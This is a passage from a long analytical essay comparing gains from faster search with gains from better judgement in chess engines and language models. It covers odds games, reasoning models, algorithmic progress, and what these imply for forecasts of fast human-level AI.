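With ten times as much thinking time, Stockfish 8 judged about one more position correctly, and Stockfish 15 judged seven or eight more. So extra speed can help here, and it might have helped more if the engines had had more than 1 GB for their tables of searched positions. But Crystal did nearly as well in 2 minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20, and it still misjudged more than 40% of the positions after 20 minutes.

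A commenter on the post explained why Stockfish's developers haven't copied Crystal. Every change to Stockfish must pass self-play tests, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this flaw. The post's author agreed that a fix was probably possible but thought the flaw went deeper, because people can solve some composed problems hundreds of moves long by seeing that every move is forced.

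### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a varied team of AlphaZero players would solve positions that a single one cannot. They trained ten players within one network, using an input label to select the player. Player 0 learned only to win. The other nine also earned a reward for keeping their pieces, on average, on different squares from those of their most similar teammate. The reward disappeared once the players were different enough, so that they didn't play badly just to be different. The team played only as many training games in total as a single AlphaZero.

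To solve a puzzle, each player runs its own search. A rule then picks one player's answer using the values that the searches returned, without knowing the solution. The table compares the team with an ordinary AlphaZero on four sets of puzzles:

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero, 1 million passes | AlphaZero, 100 million | Team, 1 million per player | Team, 100 million per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked positions (53) | 41% | 45% | 42% | 50% |
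| Long puzzles chosen to trick engines (15) | 29% | 30% | 18% | 42% |
| Hard puzzles from a programmers' forum (200) | 32% | 66% | 60% | 78% |
| Hard Lichess puzzles (560) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

With 1 million passes each, the ten players together use a tenth as much search as AlphaZero does with 100 million. They do slightly better on the Lichess puzzles and almost as well on the forum puzzles, so on those sets adding variety improved results with less computation than adding search. On the blocked positions, a hundred times more search helped AlphaZero solve about two more of the 53. The team used ten times as much search as that and solved about two more still.

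Variety does not explain all of this. On the forum puzzles, player 0 alone solved 50% with 1 million passes, against 32% for AlphaZero. Each figure comes from a single training run, so luck could explain some of the difference. A test on the Lichess puzzles isolated the effect of variety better by comparing a team of different players with the same number of attempts by player 0. The varied team solved more at every team size and every amount of search.

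The rule for choosing a player also discards some correct answers. If the team gets credit whenever any of its players is right, its score rises from 50% to 55% on the blocked positions and from 78% to 84% on the forum puzzles.

More relevant training helped far more with the blocked positions. In an experiment with a shorter training run, AlphaZero solved about 4% of them. Zahavy and colleagues then started half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without revealing the solutions, and AlphaZero solved 96%. But the improvement was narrow. AlphaZero judged 88% of unseen positions correctly when it had trained on others of the same kinds, but only 12% when Penrose's best-known position and its variations were missing from the training.

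Penrose had offered his chess position as evidence that human understanding is not purely computational. It doesn't support that conclusion, because an ordinary learning program can master the position by trial and error. It does show that AlphaZero's judgement depends heavily on having seen similar positions, while a person who knows how the pieces move can work out the draw from scratch.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

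In most positions, the engine has more knowledge than the person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could learn some of the knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack.

They compared the network's internal numbers along the moves its search preferred with those along moves it rejected, and treated each simple pattern that separated the two as a candidate concept. They showed example positions for each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded concepts that the network's processing of human games could account for, because people probably knew those already.

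Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and tried new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson than before. With only four players and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is usually but not always the same as playing well.

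I don't think knowledge that a grandmaster can pick up from a few examples is qualitatively beyond people. Nobody had found these ideas in centuries of play, but finding an idea is often much harder than understanding it. A human mind running a thousand times faster might have found some of them by itself. We can't tell from the experiment whether AlphaZero also has knowledge that people could never learn, because the researchers discarded whatever they couldn't teach to another network.

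In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a strong chess transformer. They could detect these concepts in the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The deeper layers may contain something foreign to human chess, ordinary ideas in a form that is harder to read, or just whatever the network needs to calculate its output.

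### Winning without a queen

In odds games, the stronger side starts with a piece missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal described playing such games against Stockfish 14. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100, nearly 2,500 points below Stockfish's.

| Piece missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
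| Rook | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| Knight | lost every game |

A player with an extra queen beat Stockfish by avoiding complications and trading pieces whenever he could. He won easily when Stockfish had one second per move, and again when he gave it more time and search depth. He took the results as evidence that someone with a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a much more intelligent opponent, including an AI.

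However, the value of a handicap depends on how strong the players are. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master level, around 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway.

Stockfish is also a poor test of what a strong player can do without a queen, because it assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. Against those replies, every move loses, so even unlimited speed would give an engine no basis for choosing between moves. A human master playing without a queen avoids trades and sets traps, including traps that a perfect opponent would refute.

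Leela's developers trained networks specially for odds games, but the search still undid some of the effect of that training. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains why and offers a remedy. Suppose Leela can set a trap that scores 90% if the opponent plays the natural reply and 10% if the opponent finds the refutation, while a safe move scores 30% against any reply. Early in the search, the natural reply gets 70% of the visits, so the trap is worth 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. As the search continues, nearly all the visits shift to the refutation, the trap's value drops towards 10%, and Leela chooses the safe move.

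Joshi's method freezes the shares of the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. The trap then keeps its value of 66%, while the search goes on improving Leela's own moves. He tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

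Ordinary search beyond 800 nodes made Leela's results worse, so the developers had been limiting it to about that number at queen odds. Extra speed became useful once Joshi's change gave the program a realistic model of its opponent, and searching 25 times as many nodes then raised the share of games it won from 58% to 82%.

Results against people improved greatly. According to *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best earlier result in official matches was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which played without a knight and scored 7 points out of 21 against grandmasters. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports online blitz games in which Leela played without a rook, a larger handicap, against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The comparison isn't exact, because people do worse in faster games, and *Some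 data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online odds games, warns that such statistics are probably biased in Leela's favour.

The Jerusalem event, in November 2025, was a stricter test. The players were supervised, could win prize money, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela ran on a home computer and played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once. Starting without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. Everyone who beat it at these odds had an accuracy score of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

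These results correspond to a rating of 2,321 for Leela, compared with 2,909 in the blitz games. The difference of nearly 600 points comes mostly from giving the humans about 24 times as much time. It is close to Regan's estimate of 575 points for human play in general, but the difference is approximate because the two groups of opponents were very different and many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably underrated.

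According to the same report, a person now needs to be close to international master level to break even with Leela in blitz when Leela starts without a queen. International masters are typically rated around 2,400. Even if we subtract 600 points because titotal probably had far more time than a blitz player, the required rating is about 1,800, compared with the 1,100 that was enough to beat Stockfish nine times out of ten.

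In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. At three minutes per game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added a second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, finished ahead, 20 to 14. The next closest player scored 25 to 32. Leela averaged only one to two seconds per move, and it often steered the game into closed positions where the human couldn't see how to win without giving material back.

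Kaufman expected Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the players' clocks. He had also noted in the Jerusalem report that the network for rook odds had not improved in a year, and that recent progress had come from changes to the search. One of these changes lets Leela examine more nodes once its position is no longer lost, when assuming strong replies is less of a handicap. Joshi found that in ordinary chess, assuming a very weak opponent makes an engine play worse, because it chooses moves that a strong opponent can refute.

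## Longer thinking and better models in language AI

AI forecasts are now mostly about language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to train many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models can use more computation on harder questions, as a chess engine can on harder positions, so researchers can compare the gains from longer thinking with the gains from a better model.

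### What speed means for a language model

If a faster chip doubles the number of tokens a model writes per second, the model gives the same answer in half the time. This is the purest case of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and it corresponds to searching more nodes per second in chess. The extra speed improves the answer only if the model uses the saved time to write more. Longer reasoning corresponds to searching more nodes per move, and running several copies of the model on one question corresponds to adding processors.

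Tokens are a looser measure of thinking than nodes. Each node is a position the engine searches, while a model may use a thousand tokens to restate the question or check a step that was already right.

Parallel copies help most when a right answer is easy to recognise. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, with ten attempts and 96% with 30. If a test mixes problems with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of problems. The share of problems with at least one right attempt therefore rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, until only problems the model never solves remain. Someone still has to pick out the right answers, and this is easier for formal proofs, which a program can check, than for chess moves, which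 take more search to check.

### A language model that searches

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a DeepMind language model that searches a game tree much as an engine does. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on text describing chess and three other board games or variants. Given a chess position, it lists the legal moves, estimates the winning chances after each, and writes out the position that a chosen move leads to. It learned to make these estimates from Stockfish, as Ruoss and colleagues' transformer did.

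The researchers added search in two ways. In external search, an ordinary program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at each new position. In internal search, the model writes out the search tree as text and then chooses a move. In one example, it first prefers moving the queen to d6, then looks one step further along its top three moves and finds that capturing on g6 is the only way to win. Tokens correspond closely to nodes in internal search, because a wider or deeper tree takes more text. The model played better as the number of tokens grew.

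Schultz and colleagues measured external search over a wider range. The ratings below apply only within the study's tournament, and the last column is calculated from those ratings.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain per doubling from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | – |
| 100 | 1,435 | – |
| 250 | 1,542 | 81 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 74 |

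The model gained an average of 63 points each time the number of simulations doubled between 100 and 2,000, with no clear sign of flattening. Its rating rose roughly logarithmically, at a rate not far from that of conventional engines. The researchers put the model at 2,923 without search and 3,209 with 2,000 simulations on the scale of a computer rating list. They warn that these figures are not accurate, because the list uses blitz games and the model with search is too slow to play blitz.

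The first 100 simulations added only 68 points. Without search, the model was 58 points stronger than a version with 1 billion parameters. The larger model had also made more passes through its training data, so size alone may not explain the gap. But it needs only about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per token, while the search runs the model about 100 times. Better judgement therefore took far less computation during play than a small search to add a similar amount of strength. The small search probably helped less because the model's estimates already came from Stockfish's searches.

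### Reasoning models at the board

DeepMind's model, which trained only on games and can't hold a conversation, plays much better than general-purpose language models. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average, and reasoning models won 45.4%. The models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions for making a move, which has little to do with chess.

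The best models then played a weakened version of the engine Komodo Dragon. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of 758 on a scale based on the website Chess.com, slightly above the average player's rating there.

Longer reasoning helped. When the smaller model o4-mini moved from its low reasoning setting to medium, its share of blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%, and how often it found Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Across the models tested at several settings, going from low to high raised the score against the random player by up to 20 percentage points.

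Adding copies of a model hardly helped. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at its low setting propose moves, and one copy at medium choose among them. The team did slightly better than a single medium copy with three proposers and slightly worse with five, but about 30 games per setting is too few to draw much from either difference. The copies probably share many misjudgements, and the copy that chooses can't reliably tell which proposal is right.

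The model's score depended as much on how it received the position as on how long it thought. Normally it had to request the board and the list of legal moves. When the researchers put both in the prompt, o4-mini's score at the low reasoning setting rose from 73% to 97%. Some of the benefit of longer reasoning may therefore come from avoiding procedural mistakes.

Later models are stronger. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro led one chess leaderboard for reasoning models in April 2026, with a rating of 1,869, and companies have released stronger models since. That rating and o3's 758 come from different tests, so the difference doesn't measure a year of progress. But both are so far below the rating of DeepMind's specialised model that differences between rating scales can't explain the gap. That model, with a few billion parameters trained on chess,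 plays better than general models that reason at length.

### Thinking longer has to be learned

Before reinforcement learning, companies train a language model to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The closest chess equivalent is a policy network's accuracy before any search.

Companies used to keep these figures secret. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table pairs losses from both companies with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The numbers come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's article.

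| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. o1, which reasons at length, also scores higher than GPT-4.5, which does not, even though GPT-4.5 predicts text better and came out a few months later.

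Reinforcement learning changes the model as well as the length of its answers, so this is not a clean test of speed. The same was true of AlphaZero's training, in which better judgement and the use of search developed together. These scores don't show how much of the 22 points comes from the extra tokens and how much from using each token better.

Capability doesn't rise at a fixed rate as a model gets better at prediction, either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心, the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

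A conventional engine can use any amount of extra time because alpha-beta search follows the same procedure at every depth, but a reasoning model has to learn how to use its time. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks what happens when a model thinks for longer than it ever did in training. If no training task used more than 100,000 tokens, one model might gain nothing from a million tokens, while another might keep improving. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving "compute extrapolation".

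Tillman proposes measuring it by comparing the model with its own earlier trend. If the trend predicts a gain of ten points at a million tokens and the model gains five, the slope is 0.5. He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving at their training limit, and that companies began to get past it only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some fields. Mathematics and computer security are the most likely, because partial progress in them is easy to recognise. But outsiders usually don't know how much computing a company spent on each training task, so they can't tell whether a flat curve is caused by the training limit or the difficulty of the problem.

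### Judgement per experiment

AI researchers test their judgements by running experiments, which use computing time, much as chess engines can test theirs by searching further. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much models and people gain from each hour of experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments on one processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

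The compute multiplier here works like the one in chess, but it counts hours of experiments and compares each model with the expert. GPT-4 (2023) had a multiplier of 0.03, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had one of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, have doubled about every 15 months throughout. Both trends can hold if scores improve slowly late in a run, because a slightly better model then passes the expert's final score many hours earlier. Similarly, when extra speed adds few Elo points in chess, a small Elo lead converts into a large multiplier.

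Opus 5.5 also provides a test of whether an older model can catch up by thinking longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made its predecessor, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, until it had either written 200,000 tokens or received the current experiment's results. This version's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5. It cost 1.53 times as much as an ordinary Opus 5.0 run at maximum effort, while Opus 5.5 cost about 1.08 times as much. The multiplier between the two models, measured in money, is therefore about 1.53/1.08, or 1.4.

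The estimate is rough because the comparison used only six tasks. The extra thinking made Opus 5.0 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experiments, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. Opus 5.5 may therefore have a real lead even though the results were "indistinguishable." The costs also include the coding agent and the processor, so spending on thinking alone probably rose by more than 53%. Still, the result suggests that longer thinking can make up much of the difference between one model and the next.

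Much older models often failed to improve on their first working solution and spent the rest of the time adjusting its settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the 30th processor-hour, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. The weaker model gained less from extra time, probably because it had to think of something worth trying, whereas in chess the weaker program often gained more from extra search.

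Extra time also differs from extra processors. With more time, a researcher can learn from one experiment before designing the next. Extra processors only allow more experiments at once, and the researcher has to choose all of those before seeing any of their results.

A model that can predict the results of some experiments can save the computing time needed to run them, much as a chess engine with a better evaluation can do less search. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

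However, the tasks were unusually easy to check. When the researchers withheld the scoring function on four of them, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. TasteVal therefore measures how well a researcher chooses and combines known ideas, and provides little evidence about how well they invent new ones.

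### Better algorithms or more computing

Estimates of progress in language models face the same problem as the chess rating record, because algorithms and computing budgets have grown together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated them with the equation

capability = k × ln(training computing) + b

where k is the value of extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from groups of models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes. This serves the same purpose as matches between fast and slow copies of one engine, and it avoids the problem of shared trends that weakened Thompson and colleagues' chess regression.

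On average, k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The plausible range for this factor is 1 to 50, mostly because k differed between the groups of models. With a smaller k, extra computing accounts for less of the progress and algorithms account for more.

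The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms account for roughly half of that. The researchers' range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years, and Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, because the disclosure covered only "most" models. Kaplan also thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

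Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whether they count better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs of 10^19 operations, better data was equivalent to 12 times as much computing, and better models and training methods to 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

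That is far below the factor of 6 that Ho and colleagues found. Some of the difference could come from using fairly easy tests and from leaving out reinforcement learning and companies' private methods. But leading models use around a million times more computing power than these small runs, and some algorithms, such as the transformer, help more at large scale. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic gains do not depend on scale because they lacked the data to check.

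Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how a company could check whether its algorithmic gains depend on scale. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the gain is about 3.3. The company should also train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the smaller model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5. As with Christiano's two chess matches, the difference between the two results shows how much the new methods depend on bigger computers.

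Davidson guesses that the difference is small when companies compare models a few months apart, because their computing budgets have had little time to grow. The difference could be much larger for models many years apart. Companies presumably have the results needed to test this guess, and Davidson asks them to publish those results.

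## What chess can and cannot tell forecasters about fast human-level AI

Forecasters want to know what would happen if AI systems about as capable as human researchers ran many times faster than people. Several have looked to chess for an answer and reached opposite conclusions.

### Ranking quality above speed

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared four ways to spend extra computing power on minds: run more of them, run them faster, make them larger, or design them better. He ranked the returns as

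quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Quantity comes last because one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones in turn, but some work has to happen in order and can't be divided among slow processors. For example, eight threads helped Stockfish about as much as a processor 5.5 times as fast. Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's win over a crowd of 50,000, but according to a later footnote, Kasparov was reading the crowd's online discussion during the game, which weakens the example.

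Yudkowsky argues that quality matters more than speed. He says a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, even though chip makers put in vastly more effort than chess programmers. This holds up well for leading engines, since Fruit lost to Stockfish even when Fruit had about 1,100 times as much time per move. It fails for Crafty, which gained more from faster computers than from better software.

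However, the comparison measures how fast chips and chess algorithms improved. If chips had improved faster, the old program might have won, even though good judgement would have been just as valuable. Some of the gain from "modern algorithms" is also closer to speed than to quality, as with alpha-beta. Still, the matches show that the gap between two programs can be too wide for a thousandfold speedup to close.

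Yudkowsky supports the ranking with human evolution as well as chess. He notes that humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons. He would not call sped-up humans superintelligences, though Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence includes them.

### The rating curve as a brake

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a blog series for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question this. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for over 30 years, yet Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's rate of self-improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

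rate of improvement ∝ log(intelligence)

Intelligence at time T then grows like T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, but says nobody can know for sure.

Readers objected that Elo is already a logarithmic scale. In the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so about 120 points doubles them. (A player expected to score 75% has odds of 3 to 1.) Chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so their odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.33 a year.

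Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse, by changing the scale. He considers Elo the natural measure because chess officials chose it long before this debate and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are spaced 200 points apart. The commenter Sami Liedes answered that we can learn from chess only which player is better, so the growth rate of any score assigned to that ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

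The choice of scale decides the argument. Suppose that each doubling of computing adds 73 points, as it did for Stockfish in 60-second games. Its odds then rise by a factor of 10^(73/400), or 1.52, which means they grow roughly as computing to the power 0.6. Felten's equation gives very different forecasts if we measure the output in odds:

| What a doubling of computing adds | Rate of improvement is proportional to | How intelligence grows |
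|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of Elo points, with output measured in Elo | log(intelligence) | like T × log(T) |
| 73 Elo, with output measured in odds | intelligence^0.6 | like T^2.5 |
| 120 Elo, with output measured in odds | intelligence | exponentially |
| 303 Elo, with output measured in odds | intelligence^2.5 | to infinity in a finite time |

The 303 points come from Houdini's first measured doubling, so results from real engines cover the range from slow growth to explosion. The games provide no evidence about which row applies to designing machines.

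*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from 2026, explains why switching to odds doesn't solve the problem. Odds are a true ratio scale for contests, because doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. But most work isn't a contest. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding competitions, it doesn't follow that it is 1,000 times better at coding. Even in chess, according to the essay, odds may not show how much better one player is. The best engines would never lose to a person however many games they played, so their odds of winning would be infinite. But this is largely because people eventually make a clear mistake and engines don't, and few people would call the engines infinitely better.

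Felten also predicted that ratings would level off within a few years, because Regan had estimated perfect play at around 3,600. Stockfish's developers were still reporting gains in 2026. Some current ratings are well above 3,600, but they come from other lists, so they don't show that Regan's estimate was wrong. A ceiling set by perfect play is also specific to games. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten concluded from the exercise that measuring intelligence in numbers is "fraught with complexity".

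The technologist Ramez Naam has argued against runaway growth without using Elo. An early version of his argument, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI with an intelligence of 2 could then design one with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own. But this assumes that the AI starts from scratch, whereas chess programmers kept what worked and changed the rest. If the AI's efforts add up in the same way, the square rule gives steady improvement rather than an explosion or a decline. Naam remains a sceptic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

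### Returns to research, and whether chess is a fair sample

Christiano proposed his two matches between old and new engines after a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, because he wanted to know how easily people can improve software when they put much more research into it. Forecasters often express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

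If AI systems do the research, and better software supplies proportionally more research, then the pace of progress depends on r. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, organise their analysis around whether r is actually above or below 1.

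Chess supplies only half of this calculation. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish's software improved by a factor of about 32, or five doublings. To find r, we also need to know how much the total effort grew:

| Growth in total research effort, 2013–2021 | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (one doubling) | 5 |
| 32-fold (five doublings) | 1 |
| 1,000-fold (ten doublings) | 0.5 |

The history of chess engines shows that software improved quickly, but not that research on it had high returns. Measuring those returns would require counting both the hours programmers spent and the computers they used for testing, and nobody seems to have counted the hours.

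The commenter under Christiano's post who distrusted the long, smooth chess record also argued that chess programs had improved through many narrow tricks. The commenter said that in other fields a single paper has cut the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Anyone using chess as a guide would first need a reason to think that future AI will improve the way chess programs did.

Christiano answered that he knew of very few leaps of that size on problems people already cared about, and that machine learning also advances slowly as little tricks accumulate. He expected AI that helps with research to behave more like chess, factoring or image classification than like multiplication, where nearly all progress comes from hardware. He also wanted to study several of these fields rather than rely on one.

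The critic is right that researchers can't cite the steady progress of chess engines as evidence about AI if they chose chess for that steadiness. But they didn't choose it for its diminishing returns to extra speed, or because better evaluations hold their value in deep searches, so the objection weakens those findings much less.

Yudkowsky objects more generally to arguing from comparable cases. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious comparison for advanced AI was the growth of computing power, while the economist Robin Hanson thought it was the rise of farming and industry. Another participant in these debates compared it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had failed. Yudkowsky argues that when everybody finds a different comparison obvious, they are probably extrapolating too far. He would rather model the causes of growth, though he admits that complicated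 models are hard to fit to limited data. Chess is more useful under his approach because we know why speed brings diminishing returns there and can ask whether the same causes operate in research.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used chess to estimate how long AI will take to go from ordinary human ability to the best human ability. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to champion, and backgammon programs took about two decades. If other skills are similar, general AI may also spend years within the human range.

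Grace then gave a reason why AI might cross the human range faster. By her figures, chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, while a doubling of human brain size might add about 300. She based the second figure on a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations and would raise intelligence by about two, which she took to be worth roughly 300 Elo points. She called the calculation very rough.

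The estimate for a brain twice the normal size is probably too rough to use. Nobody has a brain that large, so the estimate lies far outside the data, and Yudkowsky points out that childhood nutrition could affect both brain size and test scores. It also concerns brain size rather than speed.

### Fast dogs and chimpanzees

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Yudkowsky similarly claims that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output.

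Neither conflicts with the finite-game argument that a chess program with a useless evaluation will play perfectly if it has enough time. That program already has a procedure for finding correct moves, while the dog has no procedure that would eventually lead it to calculus. The closest chess equivalent to the dog is a network that plays without search, which can't use the time it saves by running faster.

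People are closer to the searching program, because they can write things down and follow a procedure they don't understand. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't learn linear algebra but is immortal, never bored, and has an endless paper tape. This person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and get the right answers while still not understanding linear algebra. So speed can in principle replace understanding when somebody supplies the procedure, but the time required may be absurdly long, as it is for solving chess.

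The chimpanzee example is harder to interpret because humans not only have better brains than chimpanzees but are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. Yudkowsky considers whether most of the gap comes from crossing that last threshold, the ability to pass on learning, in which case a further improvement in brain design might not bring a comparable gain. He doubts it because he thinks it unlikely that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold.

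An AI that thinks about as well as people do would be like humans, who have produced many insights in a thousand years, rather than like dogs, which may produce none in that time. Yudkowsky therefore suggests picturing a fast AI as a high-speed human civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection.

### What a 50-fold speedup is worth

Suppose that a player with fixed judgement suddenly thinks 50 times faster. That is log2(50), or 5.6, doublings. The value depends heavily on who the player is and how much time it had before:

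| Player | Elo per doubling | Total gain | Expected score against its old self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3, starting from 2,000 nodes per move | about 230 on average | about 1,300 | 99.9% |
| Houdini 3, at the rate measured from 2 to 4 million nodes | 79 | about 450 | 93% |
| Stockfish 8, at its lowest measured rate | 14 | about 80 | 61% |
| A person, if the gains stay at the rate between rapid and standard chess | 93 | about 525 | 95% |
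| A person, if the gains keep shrinking by the same percentage | 74, falling to 27 | about 260 | 82% |

The 80-point figure is almost certainly too low, since the Stockfish developers' much larger test found 73 points per doubling, not 14. The other figures are more believable but still differ by a factor of five.

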